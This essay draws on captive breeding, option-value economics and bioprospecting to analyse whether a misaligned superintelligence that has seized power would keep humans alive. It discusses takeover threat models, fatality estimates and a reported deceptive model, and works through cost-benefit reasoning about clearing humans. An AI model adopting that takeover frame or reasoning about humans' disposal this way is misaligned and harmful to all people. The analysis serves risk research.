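# What conservation biology teaches about preserving humanity under a more powerful steward

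## What is the comparison between captive species and a humanity kept by AI?

Captive breeding means breeding wild animals under human control so that their species does not die out. Zoos do this, botanic gardens do something similar for plants, and gene banks keep seeds, sperm and tissue in cold storage. Some species now exist only in such places. Biologists have studied how many individuals breed there, how much genetic variation the species lose, and how the animals cope if they are released.

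Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think humanity could end up like a captive species, alive because a far more powerful AI keeps it alive. Some argue that even an AI with no concern for humans would preserve them, because destroying them is irreversible and they might prove useful. We can use the record of captive species to examine that hope and what kind of survival it would be.

A steward is a party with enough power over a population to decide whether, where and how it lives. A zoo association is a steward, and a dominant AI would be one too. A kept population, whether animal or human, is one whose survival, numbers and living conditions a steward decides. It need not be caged or live badly. For example, a herd in a large fenced reserve is a kept population if the wardens decide how big it may grow.

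### Why people ask what an AI would do with humans

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended. Developers already encounter milder forms of misalignment. *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, in The Information, reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned.

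An indifferent AI, one that gives human welfare no weight, could kill everyone without being hostile. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts with AIs that hold effectively all power and have no motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or from outside incentives. Everyone would then die, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion that boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for energy and material. Other misaligned AIs might care slightly about people, or someone else might give them a reason to keep people alive. Mostly because of these possibilities, the notes put the expected toll of a misaligned takeover lower, at about half of the people now living, with a roughly one in four chance that nobody survives. So in a good share of the futures in which people outlive a takeover, they live on as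 a kept population.

Writers on AI have long used apes to illustrate this imbalance of power. *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (Cocke, 2026) traces the comparison to the preface of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this "the gorilla problem". In a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes, he recalls that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell (2022) argues more generally in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species, so if they build machines with superhuman intelligence, they will have to find a way to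 keep power forever over things more powerful than themselves.

The gorilla problem is about who holds the power, but it doesn't cover what the stronger party then does with the weaker one. We can learn more about that from species that people have deliberately taken into care than from gorillas in general.

### How people keep a species outside the wild

Conservationists call it in situ conservation when they protect a species where it lives, and ex situ conservation when they keep it outside its natural setting. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sets the standards in this field, and its *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014) define individuals as ex situ when they live in a restricted space, apart from many of their natural ecological processes, and under some degree of human management. Humans typically control their food,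 water, shelter, chances to breed and exposure to predators. A breeding centre counts as ex situ even if it is inside the species' own range, and so does a freezer of stored seeds.

IUCN also concedes that the boundary between wild and captive populations has blurred. Rangers feed wild animals, shoot their predators, burn their grassland on schedule and block their migration. A population managed this closely has much in common with one in a zoo. This matters for humans because an AI could keep people without moving them anywhere.

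An ex situ programme is usually meant to protect a species while disease or a collapsing habitat makes the wild unsafe, to supply animals to restore wild populations afterwards, or to support research and training that reduce the original threat. Some species depend on such programmes entirely. The Red List, IUCN's catalogue of extinction risk, classes a species as extinct in the wild if it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or outside its native range. In *Extinct in the wild*, Smith, Abeli and colleagues (2023) used global databases of zoo and garden holdings to assess these species. Most of the animal species had started from few individuals and lived in populations far too small to be demographically secure. Most of the plants depended on a small number of botanic gardens, and only a minority had seed in a seed bank.

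*Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations* (Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco, 2015) examined the studbooks, or zoo breeding records, of 14 endangered mammals. Of the 18 Sumatran tigers taken from the wild for North American zoos, 16 bred. Those 16 are the founders, the individuals from the source population whose genes start the captive one. They contributed unequally, and one male fathered 22 of the 33 cubs that the studbook credits to founding males. Other species fared worse. Only 12 of 33 wild-caught spotted-necked otters ever bred, and a single male Speke's gazelle sired 34 of the 36 young in the first generation.

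Lopsided breeding matters because of how inheritance works. An animal carries two copies of most of its genes, one from each parent, and these copies come in different versions, called variants. One measure of genetic variation is heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population differ. Each parent passes on one of its two copies to each offspring at random. The effects of chance even out among many thousands of animals, but not among a few dozen. If only one tigress carries a certain variant and all her cubs happen to inherit her other copy, the variant is lost when she dies, and breeding the remaining tigers won't bring it back. This random change in how common variants are from one generation to the next is called genetic drift, and it is fastest in small populations.

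Zoo managers limit genetic drift by choosing which animals breed together. They use the pedigree to calculate each animal's mean kinship, its average relatedness to the whole population, and give priority to the animals with the fewest close relatives. For example, managers would breed a tiger from a rare line before another son of a male with many offspring. Schulte-Hostedde and Mastromonaco point out that this method imposes monogamy on species that may not practise it and prevents animals from choosing their own partners, which may be one reason some pairs never reproduce.

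Release is the last stage, and not every programme reaches it. IUCN advises it only after people have dealt sufficiently with the threats that drove the species into captivity. Releasing animals in a part of their native range where the species has disappeared is called reintroduction. IUCN's guidelines on moving organisms for conservation distinguish this from reinforcement, which adds to an existing population, and conservation introduction, which releases a species outside its native range.

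The whole sequence sometimes works. McGowan (2017) cites a count by Hoffman and colleagues in which captive breeding was a major factor for 16 of the 68 vertebrate species whose conservation status had improved. It works better when it starts early. IUCN's *Linking in situ and ex situ efforts to save threatened species*, a motion for its world congress, attributes the plight of some of the most endangered species partly to rescuers stepping in too late.

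### Matching the two cases

People who discuss a humanity under AI care tend to conflate several questions, including whether the steward would keep humans at all. That depends on the steward's motives, which facts about captive tigers can't settle. Horses may be a more useful precedent for motives. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that when machines replaced horses, a small number stayed useful and others survived because their owners loved them. They think humans would likewise have to be useful or cared for, and they expect humans to stop being useful.

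Redwood Research sketches several ways an AI with a slight motive to preserve humanity might do so. It might leave the Earth intact, wreck the biosphere and house people in a shelter, or keep people only as uploads, which are running copies of their minds made from brain scans. An intact Earth resembles a nature reserve, and a shelter resembles a zoo. Uploads have no real counterpart in conservation, though a stored scan that nobody runs is much like a seed in a vault. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach, and uploads perhaps a trillionth. Both fractions are tiny, but it is uncomfortable that the options needing fewer resources preserve less of the world people live in.

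A steward might also keep humans but change them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the comparison with conservation using the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh. Many people who value nature would gladly alter that insect if they could. An AI with some desire to preserve humans might feel the same about some human state of mind, and produce people without music or without loneliness. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that values humans for their symmetry. Cloning the most symmetrical person alive would serve that value better than looking after everyone else.

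What people would lose depends on these choices. Biologists can calculate the loss of genetic variation most exactly, but captive animals also change in temperament and behaviour, and humans depend far more than tigers do on language, skill and custom. Some of these losses may be permanent. Good breeding can restore a population's numbers in a few generations, but it does not bring back a gene variant that no living animal or frozen sample carries, so a species can recover in number and still have less genetic variation than it had before captivity.

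| | Captive species | Humanity kept by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Zoos, breeding managers, wildlife agencies | One AI, or several that share power |
| Why the steward keeps the population | To buy time, to restock the wild, for research and education | Unknown; perhaps slight regard for humans, payment by another party, or possible future use |
| How many | Usually few; 16 founders for the Sumatran tigers | Anything from stored scans and no living person to most of humanity |
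| Who controls breeding | Managers, who pair animals by pedigree | Perhaps people themselves; perhaps the AI, through cloning or genetic engineering |
| Whether the steward plans release | Often, once the threat has eased | No known plan; the steward may itself be the threat |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. Conservationists hold animals because something outside the zoo endangers them, and in principle they can remove that threat and release the animals. After a misaligned takeover, the AI keeping humans would itself be the threat. Releasing them would mean giving up its power over people, which is a much larger concession than releasing animals into a reserve.

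The comparison with captive species can supply hypotheses and mechanisms. Genetic drift, for instance, depends on how many individuals breed and how evenly, whether the keeper is a zoo or a machine. If an AI restarted humanity from a few dozen people and let them reproduce in the ordinary way, drift would affect them too. Other mechanisms apply less directly, since humans can write things down and a very capable steward might repair what a zoo cannot.

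Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate the probability of human extinction from groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, including the rise of a newly dominant species. The starting estimates for extinction by 2070 ranged from one in ten thousand to one in six. Within the dominant-species group alone, the average share of other species driven to extinction was 6.7 per cent by one standard method and 0.5 per cent by another, a difference of about thirteen times due only to the method of averaging. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* also draws on relations between species, but argues that an AI with alien goals would be more likely to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them than to destroy them.

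The ape comparison has drawn similar complaints. Brock (2026) objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that it gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities of a machine would cause it. Carlsmith (2021) takes the risk seriously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* but still finds the chimpanzee version "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control a good deal about how they build an AI.

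## Would an AI that does not care about humans keep them in case they prove useful?

An AI that does not care about humans might still spare them in case they prove useful, if it makes sense for the AI to delay a decision it can't undo. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such a delay makes sense, mostly for decisions about land and wildlife, and their theory gives the conditions fairly exactly.

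Slight regard for humans and payment by another party are separate motives, and either could save people whom the AI had already judged useless.

### Why waiting can be worth something

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) addressed the complaint that studies of pollution had treated uncertain damage as though its size were known. Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. Both analyses dealt with irreversible decisions made by people who will know more later. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until they know more.

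OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows what farming would earn but not what the forest is worth, because the forest's genetic material might be very valuable or worth little. Keeping the forest for two periods brings 320 if the material is valuable and 60 if it isn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140 in either case.

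A government that waits can decide after it learns which case it is in. It keeps the forest in the good case and gets 320, or clears it in the bad case and gets 140, which averages 230 at even odds. A government that commits today to keeping the forest forever gets 320 or 60, which averages 190. Deciding later is therefore worth an extra 40. Clearing the forest now makes sense only if it brings in more than 230.

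Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Let K be the value of keeping the forest in the second period and C the value of clearing it then, both uncertain at the start. Someone who waits expects the average of whichever turns out better. Someone who fixes the plan in advance gets the better of the two averages. Option value is the difference:

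option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The difference can never be negative, by a theorem called Jensen's inequality. It doesn't depend on fear of risk, so it applies to an AI that is indifferent to risk as much as to a cautious government. But if clearing is the better choice in every case the AI thinks possible, both terms equal E[C], so the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing by waiting.

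Even a positive option value might not be enough reason for an AI to keep humans. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, consider a development that brings a known benefit today and then either a gain or a loss tomorrow. Waiting sacrifices only today's benefit, because the developer can still collect tomorrow's gain if the news is good. It is therefore right to develop at once if today's benefit exceeds the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Irreversibility counts against developing but doesn't rule it out. They also treat option value as a result of a properly structured analysis, not as a separate benefit to add at the start. Anyone who claims that humans have option value for an AI has to say what the AI might learn about them, how likely that is and how much it would matter.

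Option values vary a good deal in practice. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified some additional conservation of Costa Rican forests, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To decide now rather than wait to learn more, people implicitly wanted compensation of over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

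### An AI deciding whether to wait

An indifferent AI might use up the biosphere, and it might also build so much machinery around the Sun that the Earth freezes. Suppose it can start expanding at full speed now, which would kill everyone, and let G be the value of its whole future if it does.

If it waits one period instead, it loses a fraction d of G. With probability p it discovers during that period that a future with humans in it is worth V, which is more than G, and it keeps them. Otherwise it clears them after all and gets (1 − d)G. Waiting is therefore worth pV + (1 − p)(1 − d)G on average, and it beats clearing humans at once if

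p(V − (1 − d)G) > dG.

The left side is the chance of a discovery times what the discovery would add. The right side is the cost of the delay.

Keeping humans may take very little of an AI's resources. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It bases its figure of less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources on this estimate. The delay would cause a permanent loss, because the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach while the AI waits, but that loss is very small compared with what remains.

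Suppose G = 1, V = 2 and d = one billionth. Waiting is then the better choice if p is greater than about one billionth. It is hard to imagine an AI, early on, having less doubt than that about anything involving eight billion complicated organisms, so with these numbers it would wait.

V = 2 is a very generous assumption, however, because it means that humans would double G, which already includes everything the AI will ever get out of all the galaxies it reaches. Humans might instead help with a scientific problem that the AI would otherwise have solved a little later. That would add a far smaller fraction, and p would have to be correspondingly larger.

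Living humans could also do damage. People who have built one superintelligence might build another with different goals. If there is a one in a million chance that they would make the AI lose everything while it waits, its expected loss from waiting rises by a millionth of G, a thousand times the loss from the delay itself.

| What a discovery would add to the AI's future | Smallest chance of discovery that justifies waiting, if humans are harmless | The same, with a one in a million risk of losing everything |
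|---|---|---|
| As much again as G (V = 2) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| A thousandth of G | 1 in a million | 1 in a thousand |
| A millionth of G | 1 in a thousand | Waiting never pays |
| A billionth of G | 1 in 2 | Waiting never pays |

A very powerful AI could probably make the risk much smaller than one in a million. It could assign several AI guards to every human being and use only a small share of the resources of an industry that spans planets. A weaker AI could not, and it might also find that killing people was the easiest way to win a conflict with them. But the weaker AI would also have more left to learn about humans. The option-value argument works best for an AI that is too strong to fear people but still doesn't know how they might be useful, and an AI might not stay in that condition for long.

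Competition between AIs would also change the calculation. An AI civilisation as a whole loses almost nothing by waiting a few days, but a single AI that waits that long while its rivals keep building could lose much of its share. If it would lose a tenth of G, then even with V = 2, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a discovery is more than 9 per cent.

### How long the reprieve would last

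An AI that wants only to fill the universe with some pointless object, such as a particular kind of squiggle, might well keep humans at first in case they could help in a way it hadn't thought of. But its first priority would be to work out the best strategy for making squiggles, and it would get very good at this. Once it had the answer, it would no longer have this reason to keep humans.

Suppose, for example, that the AI initially sees a 10 per cent chance that humans have some important use, and that each period of research has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the use if it exists. The chance of a discovery in the first period is 5 per cent. If nothing is found, the AI thinks it less likely that a use exists, so the chance of a discovery in the next period drops to 2.6 per cent. The chance roughly halves again after each further period without a discovery.

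Suppose, as before, that keeping humans for another period loses the AI a billionth of G, and that humans are harmless. If the use would add a millionth to the AI's future, the AI gives up and clears humans after six periods without finding it. If the use would double its future, the AI gives up after 26. Humans who might be a million times more useful are therefore kept for only twenty more periods. Even if most of the delay comes at the beginning, while the AI builds shelters, each halving of the later losses adds only about one period.

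Slow learning would help far more. If a period of research had only a 1 per cent chance of revealing a use that would double the AI's future, the AI would wait for about 1,400 periods. Anyone who hopes that option value will protect humans is therefore partly hoping that the AI will be bad at studying them, which is odd to expect of a superintelligence.

It also matters how the AI learns. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish what can be learned only by developing a site from what will be learned whether or not it is developed. Nobody can be sure how much oil lies under the sea off California without drilling, so an oil company has a reason to drill some wells. Biologists who want to know whether a plant has medicinal uses can study it without clearing the land it grows on, which favours leaving the land alone. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental cases are of this second kind.

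An AI can study human bodies and societies without destroying them. But the most valuable use for humans might depend on facts about distant parts of the universe, and the AI may have to expand to discover those. That favours some expansion, though not necessarily on Earth. If a modest industry on the Moon and Mercury can build the telescopes and probes it needs, the AI can learn enough while leaving people where they are. But if it learns steadily more with every planet it takes apart, it has a reason to continue.

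The argument also depends on the loss of humans being irreversible. An AI that could recreate humans later, for instance from stored records, would lose much less by clearing them now. If recreating them took only a billionth of G, keeping them alive would save at most that billionth, and only if the AI turned out to want them. If the delay also took a billionth of G, the AI should wait only if it thinks it is more likely than not to want them back.

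The AI could also keep only some people. If a thousand people could answer its questions as well as eight billion, option value would give it no reason to keep the rest. Even where the argument succeeds, it may justify keeping the human species but very few of the people now alive.

### What an AI might want humans for

Chakrabarti (2025) addresses the argument to the AI itself, in an open letter that he hopes will end up in the training data of future systems. The letter revises one that James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote in 2023. Chakrabarti mostly assumes a reader that neither loves nor hates humans but could use their atoms for something else. He concedes that the effort is probably quixotic.

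The letter appeals to option value, arguing that an AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and should leave humans alone until it has. Chakrabarti extends this argument to the biosphere that people depend on. He adds that bringing humanity back would take a lot of resources, and that the resurrected humans would trust the AI less. If the AI is set on going ahead anyway, he asks it to at least make sure first that it can restore the Earth.

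The chance that humans will prove useful gives the AI a reason to wait before getting rid of them, but only until it learns what they are useful for. An AI running on a computer the size of a planet would presumably learn this fairly early.

Chakrabarti also suggests specific ways humans might be useful. They are an example of an intelligent species that evolved, which might help the AI understand another such species if it ever met one. Among billions of people, a few produce ideas far outside the usual range, and the rest sustain the civilisation that lets those few work. Human thinking might also differ from the AI's in ways that complement it, so the AI might benefit from keeping more than one kind of mind around.

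The AI might have some reason to keep humans as a source of data, since it would know of only one technological civilisation that arose by evolution. Even if it copied every book and scanned every brain, it would not have the data people would produce the next year. But each extra year would probably teach it less than the one before. It might also learn faster from experiments on a small population than from leaving everyone to live as they like, in which case it would have little reason to let people govern themselves.

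The suggestion about original ideas is weaker, because the AI could build other thinkers. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that humans are almost never the most efficient solution applies especially here. If the AI wants minds unlike its own, it can design a thousand kinds, many of which would need fewer resources to run than a person and be better at the task. People keep cattle because they can't yet make beef and milk as cheaply in any other way. In the model, V should include only what humans would contribute beyond the best available substitute. If the AI is a sufficiently capable engineer, that difference may be zero or negative even when humans are useful.

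Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made a popular version of the argument from curiosity. He holds that an AI built to understand the universe would preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. Such an AI could value knowledge of humans highly and still be indifferent to their welfare.

Curiosity of this kind might protect humans for longer than a search for practical uses would, since there is always more to learn about people. But the AI would be curious about other things too, and studying them would also take matter and energy. Humans would have to be more interesting than whatever it could study in their place, including artificial creatures it had designed to surprise it. The most interesting way to treat humans could also harm them. For example, an AI that wanted to understand how societies collapse could learn a lot by causing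 several to collapse. For Musk's conclusion to hold, the AI would have to remain curious about what people do when they are free.

### Sparing humans to impress someone else

Humans might also be useful to an AI as evidence of its good behaviour. The AI can't be certain that there are no other civilisations. If they are rare but expand quickly, their light may not have reached the Earth yet, so the fact that we see no sign of them is only weak evidence that they don't exist. An alien power that met the AI might want to know what it had done to its makers. An AI that had kept them could look restrained and capable of planning ahead, while one that had killed them might look like a threat. On this view, an AI should preserve its makers as a precaution, because doing so would take few resources.

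The strength of this argument depends on the AI's decision theory, meaning how it chooses given its goals and beliefs. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act that will cause the best results on average. Such an AI would spare humans only if it thought that doing so could lead to something it wanted, such as a trade agreement with aliens. If it concluded that no aliens were coming, or that they would not care what had happened to humans, it would have no further reason to spare them.

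Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Sparing humans might be good news, because it would suggest that powerful AIs tend to be restrained and that this one will get on with those it meets. But killing humans might also be good news, if ruthless AIs are the ones that usually survive. The AI's choice therefore depends on what it believes happens to AIs like itself.

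The strongest reason for such an AI to spare humans comes from functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If distant AIs reason the same way, an AI that decides to spare its makers in effect decides that those AIs will spare theirs. It may prefer a universe full of AIs that spare their makers, because they would be easier to live with.

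The weak point is the link between sparing weak creators and treating powerful strangers well. The AI wants its distant counterparts to treat other AIs well, but they could do that and still destroy the species that built them. Nations have made peace with each other for centuries while still slaughtering livestock. The AI benefits from this policy only if its counterparts regard the treatment of both groups as the same question.

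Sparing humans seems attractive because it takes almost no resources, but that means a ruthless AI could do it too, so it proves little about the AI's character. Looking after humans lavishly would be stronger evidence, but would take more resources. Aliens might also prefer other evidence. Two advanced AIs might inspect each other's workings, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Each would risk exposing itself to a stranger that might be cleverer or more deceptive, so a living human population, as more public evidence, could keep some of its value if outsiders could check it.

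Chakrabarti applies similar reasoning to the chance that the AI is living in a simulation. The people running it might be testing how the AI behaves once it believes it can get away with anything, and they might treat it well if it treats humans well. An AI that gave this even a small probability might think it worth using a billionth of its resources to treat humans well. But other testers might reward ruthlessness or not care about humans either way, so the AI would need a reason to think the kind ones are more common.

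### Payment and slight caring

Aliens could also pay an AI to keep humans. An AI that keeps humans in case a buyer appears is still acting on option value, with the likely price as V. If the AI already has a deal, its reason to keep humans doesn't depend on uncertainty and lasts as long as the payments do. Redwood Research includes bargains between parties who never communicate, which philosophers call acausal trade. Each party does what the other would want because it expects the other to reason the same way. For example, humans who kept control of their AI in another branch of reality might give a misaligned AI a little of what it wants there if it spares people here.

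The price is so low that only a tiny proportion of such parties would need to be interested. But they could spend the same resources on many other things, and they might not want what humans want. The highest bidder would decide how people survived, and might want them living freely on an intact Earth, or might be content with a few specimens or with stored scans that the AI could sell many times over.

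An AI that cared slightly about humans would keep them for their own sake rather than for their usefulness. Doing so would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. For comparison, a trillionth of the world's yearly output of roughly 100 trillion dollars is about 100 dollars, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting obscure animals, maintaining shrines to other people's gods and many other things that most people barely think about. Human preferences are varied and untidy, and an AI trained on human writing and rewarded for being considerate might well have untidy preferences too. If so, it would be surprising if none of them favoured leaving people alive.

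Sceptics point out that humans are a single example. They also stress that an AI might care about something close to human welfare, such as people's approval or their passing wishes, and satisfy that preference by changing people beyond recognition, so a slight preference of the wrong kind may be no better than none.

Even if an AI slightly prefers preserving humans to having nothing in their place, it might give them no resources, because it could still prefer almost anything else to humans. Suppose it values a galaxy full of computers at 1,000 and a preserved Earth at 1, and preserving the Earth means losing one galaxy out of a billion. An AI that simply adds up values takes the galaxy, because 1,000 is more than 1, and it makes the same choice however many galaxies it already has.

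Some kinds of caring don't depend on calculating what could be gained by removing someone. A rich landowner might refuse to demolish an inhabited village to enlarge the garden because they believe the villagers have a claim to stay. Going around the village costs little, and that cost becomes a smaller share of the estate as the estate grows, so greater wealth makes the villagers safer. An AI with even a weak disposition of this sort would readily give up a billionth of its resources to preserve humanity.

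The disagreement is therefore about how an AI's preferences are structured as well as how strong they are. Total resources matter a great deal to an AI that sets aside some share for others or respects those who were there first, but they are irrelevant to one that judges each galaxy separately by what it could best become. Keeping humans would take so few resources that an AI of the first kind could easily do it, but this is no evidence about which kind developers would produce.

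### How many people would survive

Redwood Research's notes estimate that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of all people, with a one in four chance of extinction. These estimates rest on judgements of this kind. The notes don't list usefulness to the AI among its possible motives for keeping humans alive. By their own description, the notes are low-effort and the subject is very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

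The notes put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a small motive would fail at 20 per cent. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Several AIs might be locked in an industrial race in which none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never get round to it, as people and organisations seldom do a good job of very minor aims unrelated to their main work. Together these figures give a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough.

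The notes also include a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, to which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources, and some chance that the AI wouldn't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity in about 25 per cent of takeovers and everyone in about 15 per cent.

Besides the danger from expansion, an AI might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. By the notes' estimate, this adds an 8 per cent chance of mass death and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, the notes put the average death toll from fighting during the takeover and its aftermath at about a quarter of people, with a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. A slight motive to keep humans would do little to prevent these deaths, because killing people might help the AI win or stay in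 power, and a motive worth a billionth of its resources would not outweigh losing.

The totals also depend on what counts as death. In the notes, the dead include people whom the AI alters so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become someone very different. They also include people it uploads who would object even after thinking it over. Uploads who are content with the change count as survivors. Extinction means that the takeover leaves everyone dead in this sense within 300 years.

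The 85 per cent figure affects the result most but has the least support. One reader who replied to Redwood Research accepted the general argument but put the chance of even slight caring or compensation at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That reader gave about 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, another 1 per cent to bargains with humans in other branches of reality, and most of the rest to trade with aliens. If 15 per cent replaces 85 per cent and everything else in the first step stays the same, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to 12 per cent.

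## When people keep a species for possible future use, what do they keep?

Humans have long decided what to do with weaker species, but nobody has watched a superintelligence do so. People know that extinction is irreversible, and scientists have told them for decades that an unstudied plant or frog might yield a medicine. If possible future use is a strong reason to keep living things, we should see it in what people pay to protect and in the form in which they keep it.

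### What one more species is worth

Companies have had success with bioprospecting, the search for useful chemicals in wild organisms. In *Biodiversity Prospecting*, a magazine article published by Resources for the Future, the economist David Simpson notes that nearly a quarter of American prescription medicines contain active ingredients from plants, and that doctors treat leukaemia with drugs from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar. Some conservationists therefore hoped that drug companies would pay to protect tropical forests.

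*Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) calculates how much a company should pay to keep one more species available for testing. The amount is modest even on favourable assumptions, because species can substitute for each other. Tea and coffee both contain caffeine, so a company that already had coffee plants wouldn't need tea to find it. If a useful chemical is common, the company will find it long before it tests the last species. If it is so rare that no two species share it, any particular species is very unlikely to contain it.

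Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, write the value of the last species in the search for a single drug as

v = (pR − c)(1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that a species yields the drug, R is what the drug would earn, c is the cost of testing a species, and N is the number of other species the company could test. The first bracket is the average profit from a test. The second term is the chance that all the other species fail, which is the only case where the company needs the last one.

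Simpson and colleagues set p at 12 in a million, R at 450 million dollars, c at 3,600 dollars and N at 250,000. A test then brings in 1,800 dollars on average after costs, but the company has only a 5 per cent chance of getting as far as the last species, so that species is worth about 90 dollars in one search. If companies run ten or eleven such searches a year for ever, and future income is discounted at 10 per cent a year, it is worth about 9,400 dollars. This comes to 21 dollars per hectare of forest in western Ecuador, one of the richest places for plants.

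Simpson and colleagues had chosen the value of p that made the last species look as valuable as possible. If one species in 10,000 contained the drug, each test would be far more profitable, but the other 250,000 species would almost certainly include a success, so the last one would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar. If only one in a million contained it, a test would earn 450 dollars on average and cost 3,600, so nobody would run any tests.

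Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches at random. Plants can't run away from what eats them, so they defend themselves with chemicals, especially in deserts and rainforests. Frogs have no shell and secrete toxins instead. Researchers who follow such clues will test the promising species first and avoid many failures, so a company should pay a premium for access to those species. For western Ecuador, they estimated $9,177 per hectare, which might well be enough to save a forest.

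Costello and Ward checked this by rerunning Rausser and Small's model with the species in other orders. The hectare was still worth 8,836 dollars in random order and 8,455 in the worst possible order. Nearly all of the difference between 21 dollars and 9,177 therefore came from assumptions unrelated to the clues. Rausser and Small counted only about 40,000 species, which multiplied the value by 12.5. They also assumed that the number of species rises in proportion to the area of land, when it actually rises more slowly, and this multiplied the value by another four. More searches per year and cheaper tests accounted for most of the rest.

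Costello and Ward then took a range for each quantity from published research and from laboratories that do the testing. Their average estimate for the most biodiverse region on Earth was $1.23 per hectare, or $14 if researchers know in advance which species are promising. Neither amount is enough to persuade a landowner to leave a forest standing. Companies also seem to see little value in bioprospecting. The drug company Merck invested less than $5 million in the most celebrated deal, with Costa Rica's biodiversity institute.

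The value of land for bioprospecting rises as species disappear, because fewer substitutes remain. If only 62,500 plant species were left, Costello and Ward's average value would rise to about 700 dollars per hectare, so bioprospecting might start to protect forests after a mass extinction.

### People as substitutes for one another

All of this concerns the value of gaining or losing a single species. Simpson stresses that nothing could replace biodiversity as a whole, and an AI might similarly find humanity irreplaceable but see no use for the eighth billion people. Members of one species are much closer substitutes for one another than different species are, and there are far more humans than plant species for a drug company to test.

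Suppose an AI wants to keep a human trait available, and one person in a hundred has it. If the AI keeps a thousand people at random, the chance that none of them has the trait is about 1 in 23,000. For a trait that only one person in a million has, it would need to keep about ten million people, roughly an eighth of one per cent of humanity, to be equally safe. An AI with access to medical and school records could keep fewer, because it wouldn't have to choose at random. Costello and Ward accept that clues could be worth a great deal if they let a researcher ignore unpromising leads altogether, but when the leads are people, those an AI ignores could die.

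The main weakness of this arithmetic is that it treats people as separate samples. Much of what might interest an AI exists only between people. A language needs speakers, and a surgeon needs nurses, electricity and someone to make the scalpels. Ecologists have the same problem with species. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) shows that when one species feeds on or pollinates another, accounting for this can reverse the order in which a steward should protect them. An AI that wanted to study a working civilisation would have to keep enough people to run one. If it wanted to compare civilisations, it would need several, and civilisations are much scarcer and less alike than individuals. This could raise the number of survivors considerably, though it's hard to see how it would raise it to eight billion.

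Horses went through something like this. According to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cars and tractors helped cut their numbers by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910, even though some farms could still use them and rich people still wanted them for sport. The fall would have been steeper if there had been a more convenient artificial horse. As substitutes reduce the number of horses, each remaining horse becomes more valuable, so some tend to be kept as long as they do something that nothing else can do as well.

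### Noah's ranking

A steward that can't keep everything needs some way to choose. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagines Noah with an ark too small for all the animals, where a place on board stands for money spent on a species' survival. His approximate rule gives each species a score:

score = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, or how much it differs from its nearest relative. U is its direct value to people, as food or as something nice to look at. ΔP is how much the project would raise the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost. Noah boards the species with the highest score, then the next highest, until the ark is full.

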